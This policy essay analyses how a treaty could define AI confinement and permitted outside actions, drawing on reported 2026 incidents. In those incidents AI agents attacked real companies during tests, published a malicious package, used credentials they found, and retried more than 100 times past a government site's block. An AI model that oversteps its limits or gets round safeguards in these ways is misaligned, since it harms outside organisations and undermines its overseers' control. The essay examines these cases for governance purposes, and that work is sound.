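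In four of the runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the agent used its credentials to go further into the company's infrastructure. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

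Anthropic came closest to answering the question about weights. It stated that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" or deliberately attempt to escape in any of these cases. The first claim is evidence that weight confinement held against the model's own actions, though it does not cover theft by someone else. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

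Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access during a test with Irregular and hacked another organisation, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The News carried a statement in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test because the fictional target had the same name (Willison, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

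The number of incidents is unclear. The testing company Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures all concerned the issue Anthropic had already made public, and that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario. But Anthropic described three different scenarios. Irregular has not published a total, as Centers (2026) pointed out in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*.

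### Kimi K3 and the Australian government sites

One case may have breached none of the three kinds of confinement, even though it best fits the popular picture of a breakout. Frontier Security, an American firm, was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with free sandbox software from AISI. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model, which was supposed to solve a hacking task, went online, copied the answers from a public GitHub page and read them. It hacked no one, and no report mentions a change to any outside system.

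The word "sandbox" was also disputed. The test environment allowed some outbound traffic, including to GitHub. Frontier called this a leak and argued that the model's use of it showed a lack of internal guardrails. AISI replied that users of its software are responsible for configuring it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

The Australian cases differ from the rest because the agents' tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated blocks and entered nonpublic areas of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australian officials said the agent had read nonpublic files and written files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such reports. The officials knew of no access to personal Medicare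 information, and OpenAI notified the government.

Also in June, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare blocked an agent that was looking for one figure on the cost of skin medicines. After more than 100 further attempts, the agent got the file, which was public, from a server meant for unreleased versions of the site. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) takes this case from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studied the public logs of a web-scanning service. Transluce attributed roughly 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 to agents, and stressed that their tasks were not about cybersecurity. Some agents that couldn't get the data they needed began testing the websites for common weaknesses, though none of the intrusion attempts Transluce identified appears to have worked.

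### Faults in the tests or a wider risk

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. On this view, the testers gave hacking tasks to agents built for hacking, in flawed or deliberately permissive environments, and the agents carried them out. Anthropic similarly judged its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. Martin thought the failure they shared was that nobody was monitoring the tests properly.

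OpenAI has some evidence that a different setup and better monitoring would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the attack, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and instructions that customers get. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both findings come from the company whose safeguards failed, and the monitoring estimate was made in hindsight.

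Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thinks the problem is harder to fix. Agents from several developers chose routes that their operators had not authorised, even though those developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this. OpenAI's investigation gives his view some support. It found that models had earned rewards during training for getting around broken tools by probing their surroundings, and that they did so more and more often over one training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted this finding.

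Mitchell's explanation fits the Irregular cases best, because the models there were given a hacking task and falsely told that nothing was real. It fits the others less well. The OpenAI agents that began the trouble in May were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein database, and the agents in Australia were looking for health statistics. Nobody had asked any of them to hack, so these cases are better evidence of a wider risk than the attack on Hugging Face, although they did far less damage. Neither they nor AISI's 10 runs out of 122 show how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave this way.

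The dispute matters less for a treaty than for the developers. A badly configured test is one way confinement can fail, and a company whose server an agent has altered is no better off if the agent treated the server as part of a simulation. Most of these incidents began in tests, so a treaty that copied the AI Kill Switch Act's testing exception could exclude them.

In the table, "not stated" means that none of the published accounts cited here settles the point.

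| Case | Weight confinement | Execution confinement | Action confinement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test (Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not stated | Unclear; a member of the public opened the agent's code in an isolated environment | Failed | Accounts and materials that later agents reused; AISI and GitHub removed material from GitHub |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Not stated | Failed | Failed | A remote-control program, stolen data and credentials, administrator accounts and signing keys |
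| Anthropic's three incidents | Held against the model's own actions, according to Anthropic | Failed in at least one incident, when 15 systems ran the package | Failed | The package, for about an hour; the fate of the agent's accounts is not stated |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Failed, if Mann's source is right about the changes | Not stated |
| OpenAI model in an Irregular test | Not stated | Not stated | Failed if breaking into a website counts as changing it | Not stated |
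| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Does not apply, because the weights are public | No failure reported | No failure reported; the model copied public files | Nothing reported |
| Australian Medicare statistics service | Not stated | Not stated | Failed | Files on an internal server; their removal is not stated |

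## Where a developer's infrastructure ends

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a machine that Modal owned and one of its customers had rented. Nobody would call that machine OpenAI's infrastructure. But if OpenAI had been the customer, the machine could count as its infrastructure or not, depending on whether the term is defined by the building a machine is in, who owns it, who rents it or who controls it.

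A treaty has to settle this because weight confinement and execution confinement both refer to approved places. Drafters could define those places by physical premises, by ownership, by administrative control or by a declared list. Five common arrangements show how the tests differ:

- A developer serves its model from machines that it rents in a cloud company's data centre.
- The weights stay in the data centre, but the harness runs on a customer's laptop and carries out commands there.
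- A testing contractor hosts a simulated network, and the developer connects its model to it.
- A cloud company abroad holds a copy of the weights, with the developer's consent, and serves the model to its own customers.
- The developer has published the weights, and anyone may run the model.

Action confinement needs a wider boundary than the other two kinds do. A customer's laptop is not part of the developer's infrastructure, but it is not an outside system either, because the user controls it. If a treaty used one word for both boundaries, it would be unclear whether an agent had broken the rules by running a script for its user on that laptop.

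### Premises and ownership

The simplest clause would cover every computer at a site the developer occupies. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on location because buildings stay in place and inspectors can visit them. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each declared chip facility within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

A premises rule works well enough for weights in a developer's own data centre, but badly for weights in a rented one. The developer doesn't occupy the cloud company's building, so on a strict reading its model has always been outside the boundary. If the drafters instead count the whole building as inside the boundary, that includes the other tenants' servers, and an agent could break into one of them without leaving the boundary.

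Even a treaty about hardware has to account for connections between buildings. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips are networked to work on a job together. The last two criteria can apply to chips in different buildings.

An ownership clause would cover the computers the developer owns, and purchase records would help prove compliance. But someone else may own the machines in any of the five arrangements. A developer that rented its computers would be in breach as soon as the treaty took effect.

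If a developer's infrastructure is defined as the machines it "owns or leases", the definition has to exclude any that an agent acquired without prior human approval. Otherwise, an agent with access to a company payment account could expand its own boundary by renting a server from a host that nobody had approved, since the server would count as inside the boundary as soon as the lease began.

### Administrative control

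Administrative control means the power to configure a machine, watch what it does and stop it. Security officials already draw boundaries in roughly this way. NIST's glossary defines a *system boundary* as covering all the components that an official is to authorise for operation, except connected systems that are authorised separately. NIST's risk management guide, as quoted by the software firm Rise8, adds that the parts of a system are "generally under the same direct management". The guide also gives organisations flexibility in choosing the boundary. That flexibility is reasonable when an agency is securing its own system, but a state would be unwise to give it to a rival.

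FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has moved towards defining scope by what a resource does. *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* proposed to cover resources that the provider manages and that handle federal information or are likely to affect its security. *20x Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) let providers use such a scope "in place of a traditional FedRAMP Boundary". The current rule, in *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), no longer mentions management by the provider. It covers all resources likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security, so a provider can't leave out a critical machine just because another company runs it.

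A treaty drafter could combine the two ideas by defining the developer's infrastructure as every computer that holds the weights, runs the agent's code or could interfere with either, and that the developer is entitled to configure, monitor and stop. The word "entitled" is essential because agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems, and a test of mere ability would have made the victim's servers part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

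This clause rightly counts the rented cloud as the developer's infrastructure. The developer installs the software, reads the logs and shuts down its virtual machines, although the cloud company can also cut the power. The customer's laptop doesn't count, because the customer decides what runs on it. The developer can make the model stop responding, but a script already running on the laptop will keep running.

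When a contractor runs a test, the developer can stop the model, but the contractor configures the network. All four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) stemmed from an outside partner's misconfigured test environment.

The cloud partner abroad causes the most difficulty. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the models run in deployment accounts that their developers cannot enter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design meant to keep AWS's own staff out too, with exceptions for particular models. Some developers require that people be able to review inputs and outputs. AWS's *Data retention* describes settings that allow this, but notes that AWS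 does not currently share customers' content with the developers.

These arrangements protect customers' privacy, but they stop the developer from configuring or watching a copy of its own model. If the treaty requires all three powers, that copy is on nobody's infrastructure. If any one power is enough, two companies may qualify, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong. A better treaty would make one named company answerable for each machine, even if that company delegates some of the work.

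### A declared list

Drafters could also list what is inside the boundary instead of describing the boundary itself. The EU code of practice already expects developers to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. Scher and colleagues would have states register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in large clusters, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Since 2 November, FedRAMP (2026) has listed the third-party resources inside each certified service's scope on its public marketplace.

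A list of the developer's infrastructure gives a clear answer in hard cases. If a contractor's test network is on the list, it counts as part of the infrastructure, whoever owns the building. But the sandboxes that agents use may exist for only a few seconds, so a quarterly list of machines would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The drafters would have to list cloud accounts instead. An account can hold any number of machines, so its entry would need to limit who may add machines and what they may be used for.

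States could also list too much. A government that wanted more freedom to act might declare a cloud company's entire network, or even servers whose owners don't know about the treaty. Each entry should therefore require the consent of whoever controls the machine or account, and the other party should have a chance to object.

| Arrangement | Premises the developer occupies | Machines the developer owns | Machines the developer is entitled to control | Declared machines and accounts |
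|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | Outside, unless the whole building counts | Outside, unless leases count | Mostly inside; the cloud company controls the hardware | Inside, if the list names the account |
| Customer's laptop | Laptop outside, weights inside | Laptop outside | Laptop outside | Impractical, because every customer's laptop would need an entry |
| Contractor's test | Test network outside | Test network outside | Divided between the two companies | Inside, if listed before the test |
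| Cloud partner abroad | Outside | Outside | Outside, if the developer cannot enter the account | Inside, if the partner consents |
| Published open weights | No limit on other people's copies | No limit on other people's copies | No limit on other people's copies | Cannot be complete |

The most workable boundary is probably a declared list of sites and accounts, limited to those the developer lawfully controls. Premises and ownership are poor ways to define a developer's infrastructure, but they are still useful as evidence because they help an inspector find a machine and its owner.

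This boundary would still leave the laptop outside. That may be the right answer, but a promise of execution confinement with no exceptions would then ban a popular kind of product. If the states don't want that, they will need a separate rule that lets an agent run code on its user's own machines, with the user's permission.

### Open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot configure, watch or stop the copies that other people run, and it may not know that they exist. A cloud company may have only partial control over copies run on its machines. AWS, for example, lists several ways to run DeepSeek's R1 model, or smaller models derived from it, on its machines. It offers organisations tools to restrict access to these models, but the tools don't work on copies that customers import themselves or run directly on rented machines.

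The treaty could exempt published models altogether. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* does this for its security duties, which last until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". For a promise about actions, the same exemption would be a serious loophole, because a state could have a model published and then use it for the intrusions it had promised to prevent.

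Alternatively, the treaty could bind whoever runs the model. The boundary would then surround the operator's infrastructure, and the operator would have the duties that a developer has for a closed model. This is realistic for government agencies and large companies, but much less so for a person with a few chips at home, whom neither state may be able to find. A state could promise to outlaw such conduct and act on reports of it, but it could hardly promise that nobody would do it.

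The states could also restrict publication. This would keep future models within someone's boundary, but it would sacrifice some of the research and competition that open models allow, and it would fall more heavily on a state whose leading developers publish their weights. It would not affect copies that people already have. Scher and colleagues, who favour far stricter controls than most governments would accept, concluded that preventing the use of published models was not feasible. They would instead restrict large modifications by banning further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

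Of these options, only binding the operator keeps existing agents under a duty, so a treaty about actions should include it even if enforcement is patchy. The two states could add limits on publication later if they agreed that a particular model was too dangerous to release. Any exemption should cover only the duty to keep the weights secret.

### What an agent has reached and what it could reach

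All of these tests concern machines that somebody could name in advance. An agent on the open internet also makes connections as it works, and a treaty could base its test for these on either what the agent has been seen to reach or everything it could reach. For example, OpenAI's package store had a flaw that allowed agents to get onto the internet, but the logs would have shown no such connection until an agent used it.

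*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) measured how much a defender can miss by relying on observation. Suppose a network has four computers, numbered 0 to 3, and a defender wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. Only the links 0–1 and 2–3 work at even-numbered steps, and only 0–2 and 1–3 work at odd-numbered steps. A defender who inspects the network at an even step finds no link between the two pairs and so blocks nothing. A message can then travel from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

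Suppose that *A* links across the boundary are always on and *R* more are on at only one step in a cycle of *T* steps. An inspector who looks once will usually see *A* links, but a permanent block has to cover *A* + *R*. In Takashita's simulated network of 16,384 computers with a 14-step cycle, 2 links were always on and 8,192 came on once per cycle, so the inspector would usually see 2 links but need to block 8,194.

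An inspector who starts at a random moment and watches *w* of the cycle's *T* steps will catch the hidden links with probability *w*/*T*, so watching half the cycle gives an even chance. If the adversary can wait until the inspector has finished and then choose a step the inspector did not see, only watching the full cycle gives any protection.

These numbers come from a network designed to have this property. After allowing for growth, Takashita found that maps of the real internet showed at most about twice as many connections at any point over two years as in a single snapshot. An inspector would miss little on an ordinary network, but an agent that chooses when to make a connection is closer to the patient adversary.

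Takashita also compared the two approaches on software. A trading program's safety test searched its code for forbidden names, such as that of a function that places orders. Takashita wrote a checker that instead traced every function each part of the program could end up calling, then planted eight faults in the program. The checker caught all eight, and the old test caught two. On another program, however, the checker at first found only 3 of the 11 entry points that led to dangerous functions, because it could not follow some of the program's internal messages. A claim about everything a system could reach can therefore be wrong if the analysis misses some of the system's connections.

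Finally, Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools. It had 143, of which 43 were visible at the start of the session and 100 appeared only when the agent searched for more. The visible tools already covered all ten kinds of effect in the inventory, from writing a file to contacting a person, so the hidden ones added no new kinds, though Takashita had expected them to. One of the visible tools was a shell, which runs almost any command. The shell could produce five of the ten kinds of effect, including reaching the network, so removing every other tool that could produce them made no difference. The other five needed credentials that the shell did not have.

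The inventory covers one session with one agent, which classified the tools from their descriptions, and it does not account for permission checks on individual calls. It does not show how much a typical agent can reach, but it is a good reason not to define a boundary by tool names.

Credentials seem to be a firmer limit, but only on the developer's own systems. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting an agent's permissions afresh for each task, and argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable it is. That is right about the developer's systems, but on the open internet an agent may find other people's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.

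A drafter would also struggle to list in advance everything an agent could reach, because its tools come from several parties. *Agentao* (2026) presents a design for a harness that developers can build into other software. The tools may come from the harness, its host program, plug-ins or outside services, and some are themselves agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that one action can set off effects across tools, other agents and external services. A user who installs a new tool could therefore make an earlier description of the agent false, even if the developer changes nothing.

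The treaty can address this by setting a default instead of a complete list. Takashita's checker will not run if the code contains a relevant destination that its map does not cover. A treaty could similarly treat any new tool as outside the boundary until someone declares what it can reach. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, has a milder version of this rule. Its built-in tools run freely, but by default the user must approve each call to a tool that reaches beyond the agent's own environment, including tools the user installed.

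An agent with a shell and an unrestricted connection can send a request to almost any public server. If "could reach" included every such server, the treaty would ban agents from the open internet. For execution confinement, it is more useful to ask which machines the agent could run code on, given its tools, its credentials and any known flaws. A developer can answer that for its own systems and keep the answer up to date. It can then use logs of what the agent has actually reached to check the answer, but not to replace it.

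### Infrastructure in several states

A system can stay on its developer's infrastructure and still cross a border. Suppose a developer in one state rents machines in a second state from a cloud company based in a third. A declared list could put those machines inside the boundary, so moving the weights between them would not be a breach. The rival government might still care a great deal if the second state had weak security or was a military ally of the first.

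An agent can also leave the developer's infrastructure without leaving the country, for example by breaking into a server across the street. A definition of confinement therefore needs separate clauses for infrastructure and territory. Commercial terms don't help with this distinction. AWS promises that requests to a model stay in "the AWS network", but that network extends across many countries.

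Drafters also have to decide which state is responsible for a machine abroad. Scher and colleagues would make each state responsible for the chip clusters "within their jurisdiction". This works for hardware because the host state can send police to the building. For agents, the same rule would give developers an incentive to host them elsewhere. A developer could serve its model from a country outside the treaty, and the developer's home government could say that nothing in its territory had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by denying non-members the relevant chips, but a treaty about conduct might have no similar way to do so.

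The treaty would remove that incentive if it made the developer's home state responsible wherever the machines are. The home state can fine the company or order it to stop, but it cannot enter a foreign data centre without permission. The two duties fit together fairly well if the home state is responsible for what the agent does and a host state that has joined the treaty is responsible for access to the machines. If the host state has not joined, the treaty could require the developer to obtain that access by contract before the site goes on the list, and to keep the weights out of any country where it cannot obtain it.

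## Which outside actions count and whose permission they need

A declared list of sites and accounts can define where a developer's infrastructure ends, but an agent on an approved machine can still delete a stranger's records. Action confinement needs a separate rule about what an agent may change outside that boundary and whose permission it needs. Computer scientists have had such a rule since 1982. It is too strict for the internet, but relaxing it step by step shows what treaty drafters would have to decide.

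### From no effect to permitted effects

The inside state, *I*, is everything on systems controlled by the developer or by the person or organisation using the agent, including the weights, the logs and the user's files. The outside state, *O*, is everything on all other systems. The bicycle shop's agent changed only *I* when it wrote its script, but *O* changed as well when the directory replaced the old address.

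The simplest rule would be that the agent never affects *O*. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this idea exactly and calls it noninterference. The paper describes a computer system as a machine with users, states and commands. One function determines how each command changes the state, and another determines what each user then sees. A group of users does not interfere with everyone else if deleting all of the group's commands would never change what the others see.

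To apply this to an agent, let *h* be a history, meaning a list of every command that anyone issues, in order. Let *h*⁻ be the same list without the agent's commands, and let see(*h*) be what people outside can see after *h*. Noninterference requires that

see(*h*) = see(*h*⁻) for every possible history *h*.

The definition suits military computers, where a clerk with low clearance should not be able to detect what officers with higher clearances are doing. SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, says the definition has been quite successful as a formal basis for such systems.

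Any agent that sends a web request violates the equation. Suppose a history has two commands: the agent requests the directory's home page, and a volunteer then opens the server's log. The volunteer sees one line, but the log would be empty without the agent's command, so the two sides of the equation differ. The equation has to hold for every history, so one such case is enough to violate it. Switching off the log would not help much, since the server would still take a moment to reply and another visitor might notice the delay.

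Goguen and Meseguer also defined looser rules. One lets a group affect others only through a listed set of commands, which they called a channel. For an agent, the channel could be web requests, but this rule would not separate the honest correction from the malicious deletion, since both are web requests. Their conditional rule is more useful because, much like permission on the internet, it makes a command's permitted effects depend on what has happened before. In one example, a user's command can have no effect until someone with the authority to pass on that ability does so, and someone with the authority to revoke it can later take it away.

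A treaty could therefore require permitted effects instead of no effects. Let Δ(*a*, *h*) be the change to *O* that the agent's action *a* causes after history *h*, and let *P*(*h*) be the set of changes permitted at that point. Action confinement holds if

Δ(*a*, *h*) ∈ *P*(*h*) for every action *a* that the agent takes.

An action that changes nothing outside is allowed automatically. The permitted set, *P*, depends on the history because booking a hotel may be fine before the user cancels the trip but not afterward.

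A workable rule would say that an agent "causes" the server's immediate response, whatever the agent's programs do later, and whatever a person does because the agent set out to get them to do it. If the rule covered only the immediate response, it would place no limits on what a program the agent left running could do the next day. A rule that covered every difference the agent made to the world would be too broad, because it would include a customer's decision to cycle to the new address and buy a tyre.

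A definition based on "change" could also miss an agent that copies a ministry's entire archive, since copying might alter nothing on the server except a few lines in a log. The drafters can close this gap by counting entry as a change. If a server opens a session for the agent that it would not open for the general public, *O* is different, and that session has to be in *P*. Under this rule, the OpenAI model that broke into a real website during an Irregular test breached action confinement even if it never altered a file there.

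Writing the formula is only a small part of the work. Goguen and Meseguer divided the task of securing a system into four stages: finding out what a community needs, stating those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical. Deciding what goes in *P* is part of the first two stages.

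### Grades of action

Nobody could list every permitted change on the internet, so *P* has to consist of general rules. A good first step is to sort actions by how safely an agent can assume that the outside system's owner agrees to them.

| Action | What changes outside | What normally shows the owner's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | A line in a log | Publication of the page |
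| Posting | New text that other people see | An open comment box or correction form |
| Buying | An order, a payment and the seller's stock | An offer to the public, on the seller's terms |
| Opening an account | A record that the agent can use again | A public sign-up page and truthful answers |
| Using credentials that it found | A session that the owner intended for someone else | Very little, short of the owner's direct consent |
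| Running code on someone else's machine | A program under the agent's control | A rental agreement or an invitation to run code |
| Persuading a person to act | Whatever that person has the power to change | The person's agreement, if the agent was honest |

The grades do not reflect how much harm the actions cause. An agent that buys the wrong shares could do far more damage than one that runs a three-line script on a stranger's server.

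Reading a public page belongs in *P* for almost everyone. The Convention on Cybercrime (2001) obliges its parties to make hacking a crime. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) treats running a public website as consent to visits from any other web user, and it accepts that people use bots to fetch information. But the convention also has an offence of system interference, which covers anyone who deliberately and without right sends data so often, or in such quantities, that the owner can hardly use the system. An agent that only read the directory, but did so a million times an hour, could therefore leave *P*.

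Credentials that an agent finds are a difficult case because the server accepts them. Nothing in the request distinguishes the agent from the person they were issued to, as when OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. But the owner has restricted access and issued those credentials to someone else.

Persuasion comes last because it can produce almost any change, and the person who makes the change may be authorized to make it. If the open-source maintainer had approved the malicious code from the UK AI Security Institute's test, the code would have entered the project by the normal procedure. Computer-crime law is also weakest here because, according to the Explanatory Report, sending an email or a file to a system does not by itself count as "access" to it. A treaty would need a separate rule that agreement does not count if the agent obtained it by lying about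 who was asking or what the requested action would do.

### Booking a trip

An agent doing ordinary work can pass through several grades of action in a few minutes. Suppose an employee asks her company's AI agent to book two nights in Lyon for a trade fair. The agent reads train timetables and hotel pages, then puts a train seat in its basket. The railway's website may hold that seat for 15 minutes, so even browsing can stop another passenger from buying it.

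The hotel gives a discount to members, so the agent opens an account in the employee's name and pays with the company card. The train arrives after midnight, so the agent writes to the hotel to ask whether someone could keep the front desk open, and a receptionist agrees. The agent has now read, made a purchase, opened an account and persuaded a person to act, and nobody involved would object to any of it.

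Suppose the agent also finds a document that another company carelessly left online, containing the login for that company's cheaper hotel rate. Using the login would save €80. The employee might be pleased, and the hotel's server would accept the password, but the hotel gave that rate to the other company. The agent could also do wrong without any credentials, by falsely telling the receptionist that the traveller was ill and needed a bigger room.

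A treaty that banned opening an account and every higher-graded action would ban this trip, while one that allowed persuasion in general would allow the lie. An action's grade shows how much evidence of permission the agent needs, but whether the action belongs in *P* depends on whether the agent has that permission.

### Four people who can say no

At least four parties can permit or refuse what the agent does to arrange the trip to Lyon. The developer decides what its model may do for anyone, through its usage policy and technical limits. The company that deploys the agent may set a budget and forbid certain websites. The employee decides to go to Lyon. The hotel and the railway decide what the agent may do on their systems.

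One organisation can hold several of these roles. When OpenAI tested its own models, it was the developer, deployer and user. In the British test, the institute deployed models that other companies had developed. The developers had given it permission to switch off their filters against cyber misuse. It did not have permission from GitHub or the maintainer, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have given that permission for them.

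In a treaty between rival states, the outside owner's permission matters most, because the owner may be a company or ministry in the other state. The drafters should not require all four permissions for every change. If they did, booking an employee a hotel farther from the station than she had asked for could breach international law. But the owner's permission is not always enough, because a hosting company will rent a server to an agent that nobody has told to rent one. The treaty could also require a named person at the deploying organisation to approve changes that give an agent lasting powers, such as new accounts and machines.

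The agent also needs a rule for when it cannot finish its task with the permissions it has. For example, the only hotel rooms left in Lyon may be those reserved for the other company. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft for the company's own models, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around its rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). So if every way of booking a room leads outside *P*, the agent should report that it could not book one.

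This rule addresses a problem, since many of OpenAI's agents and some of the British institute's had tasks that were impossible or looked impossible. The institute had not told its agents what was forbidden, and a duty to fail would have helped them more than a longer list of prohibitions. But the rules are Microsoft's, so they would protect the hotel only if they required the hotel's permission.

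The code is also still a plan. It should guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was still asking for comments in September. We don't yet know how reliably a model trained on the code would give up.

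### When the user agrees and the owner objects

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected to this even though the users wanted it. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The dispute has been in the courts for much of 2026.

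Amazon could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter then counts as unauthorised access. On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge found Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given.

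The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges thought that the users, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, and had done so through their own computers. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

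The EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, thinks this is correct both legally and technically, because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, was less sure. Amazon had made its wishes clear, and Goldman asked why the law should not back them. But he also expects website owners to claim too much if the law backs whatever they want, so that ordinary people would have to check for permission before visiting a website.

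The ruling is a poor guide for a treaty because the judges decided who had entered Amazon's computers, not whether Amazon's refusal counted. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort law. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Their reasoning may not extend to the bicycle shop's agent, which sent its request from a rented machine in a data centre rather than the owner's computer.

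Terms of service raise a further problem, since most people never read them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not commit a crime under the CFAA when he used his valid login to a law-enforcement database for a forbidden purpose. The majority described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system or a particular area of it, as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. The EFF welcomed the decision because the lower court's approach would have let private companies make their terms of use criminally enforceable. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract can bar access or only a technical barrier can.

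Gates are a sensible test for entry, but they do not settle what an agent may do once inside. The directory of local businesses lets anyone edit it, so its gate is up for an agent that wants to delete a rival shop's listing, even though the volunteers invited corrections, not the deletion of true entries. The Budapest Convention makes entering a system a separate offence from damaging, deleting or altering data. A treaty that defines *P* by changes would make the same distinction.

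The drafters still have to decide how much an owner's written rules should count. If every breach of a website's terms breached the treaty, any company could put a foreign government in breach by adding a sentence to terms that few people read. But if written rules never counted, owners who had told a developer to keep its agents away would have no protection until they built a technical barrier.

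A reasonable compromise would treat either a technical barrier or a direct notice to the agent's operator as a refusal. General terms of use would remain a matter for private law. Under this rule, the agent that made more than 100 further attempts after an Australian institute blocked it acted against a refusal, even though the file it wanted was public. So did the agent in the British test that AISI reported had used an anonymity network to get round some of GitHub's restrictions.

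Amazon's letters to Perplexity would also count as a refusal, which makes the compromise stricter than the Ninth Circuit's decision. The states could agree to exclude minor cases so that disputes about shopping don't become diplomatic disputes. The Budapest Convention lets each party decide whether to exclude petty misconduct, but rival states would do better to agree on one threshold.

### Four wordings, four answers

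Existing texts describe an action that should not have happened in at least four ways. The White House Accord uses "unintended", and security standards usually use "unauthorised". Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention covers intentional access to a computer system "without right". The scientists' statement from Beijing uses "without explicit human approval", but only when it forbids copying and self-improvement.

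All four would cover an agent that broke into a hospital when nobody had asked it to. They differ on less obvious cases:

| Case | Unintended | Unauthorised | Without right | Without explicit human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company tells its agent to break into a competitor's server | Not covered | Covered, if the server owner's authority is what counts | Covered | Not covered |
| Nobody asks, but the agent corrects a shop's address in an open directory | Covered | Not covered, if the directory's authority is what counts | Not covered | Covered |
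| A user sends an agent to a shopping site whose terms ban agents | Not covered | Disputed | Depends on national law | Not covered |
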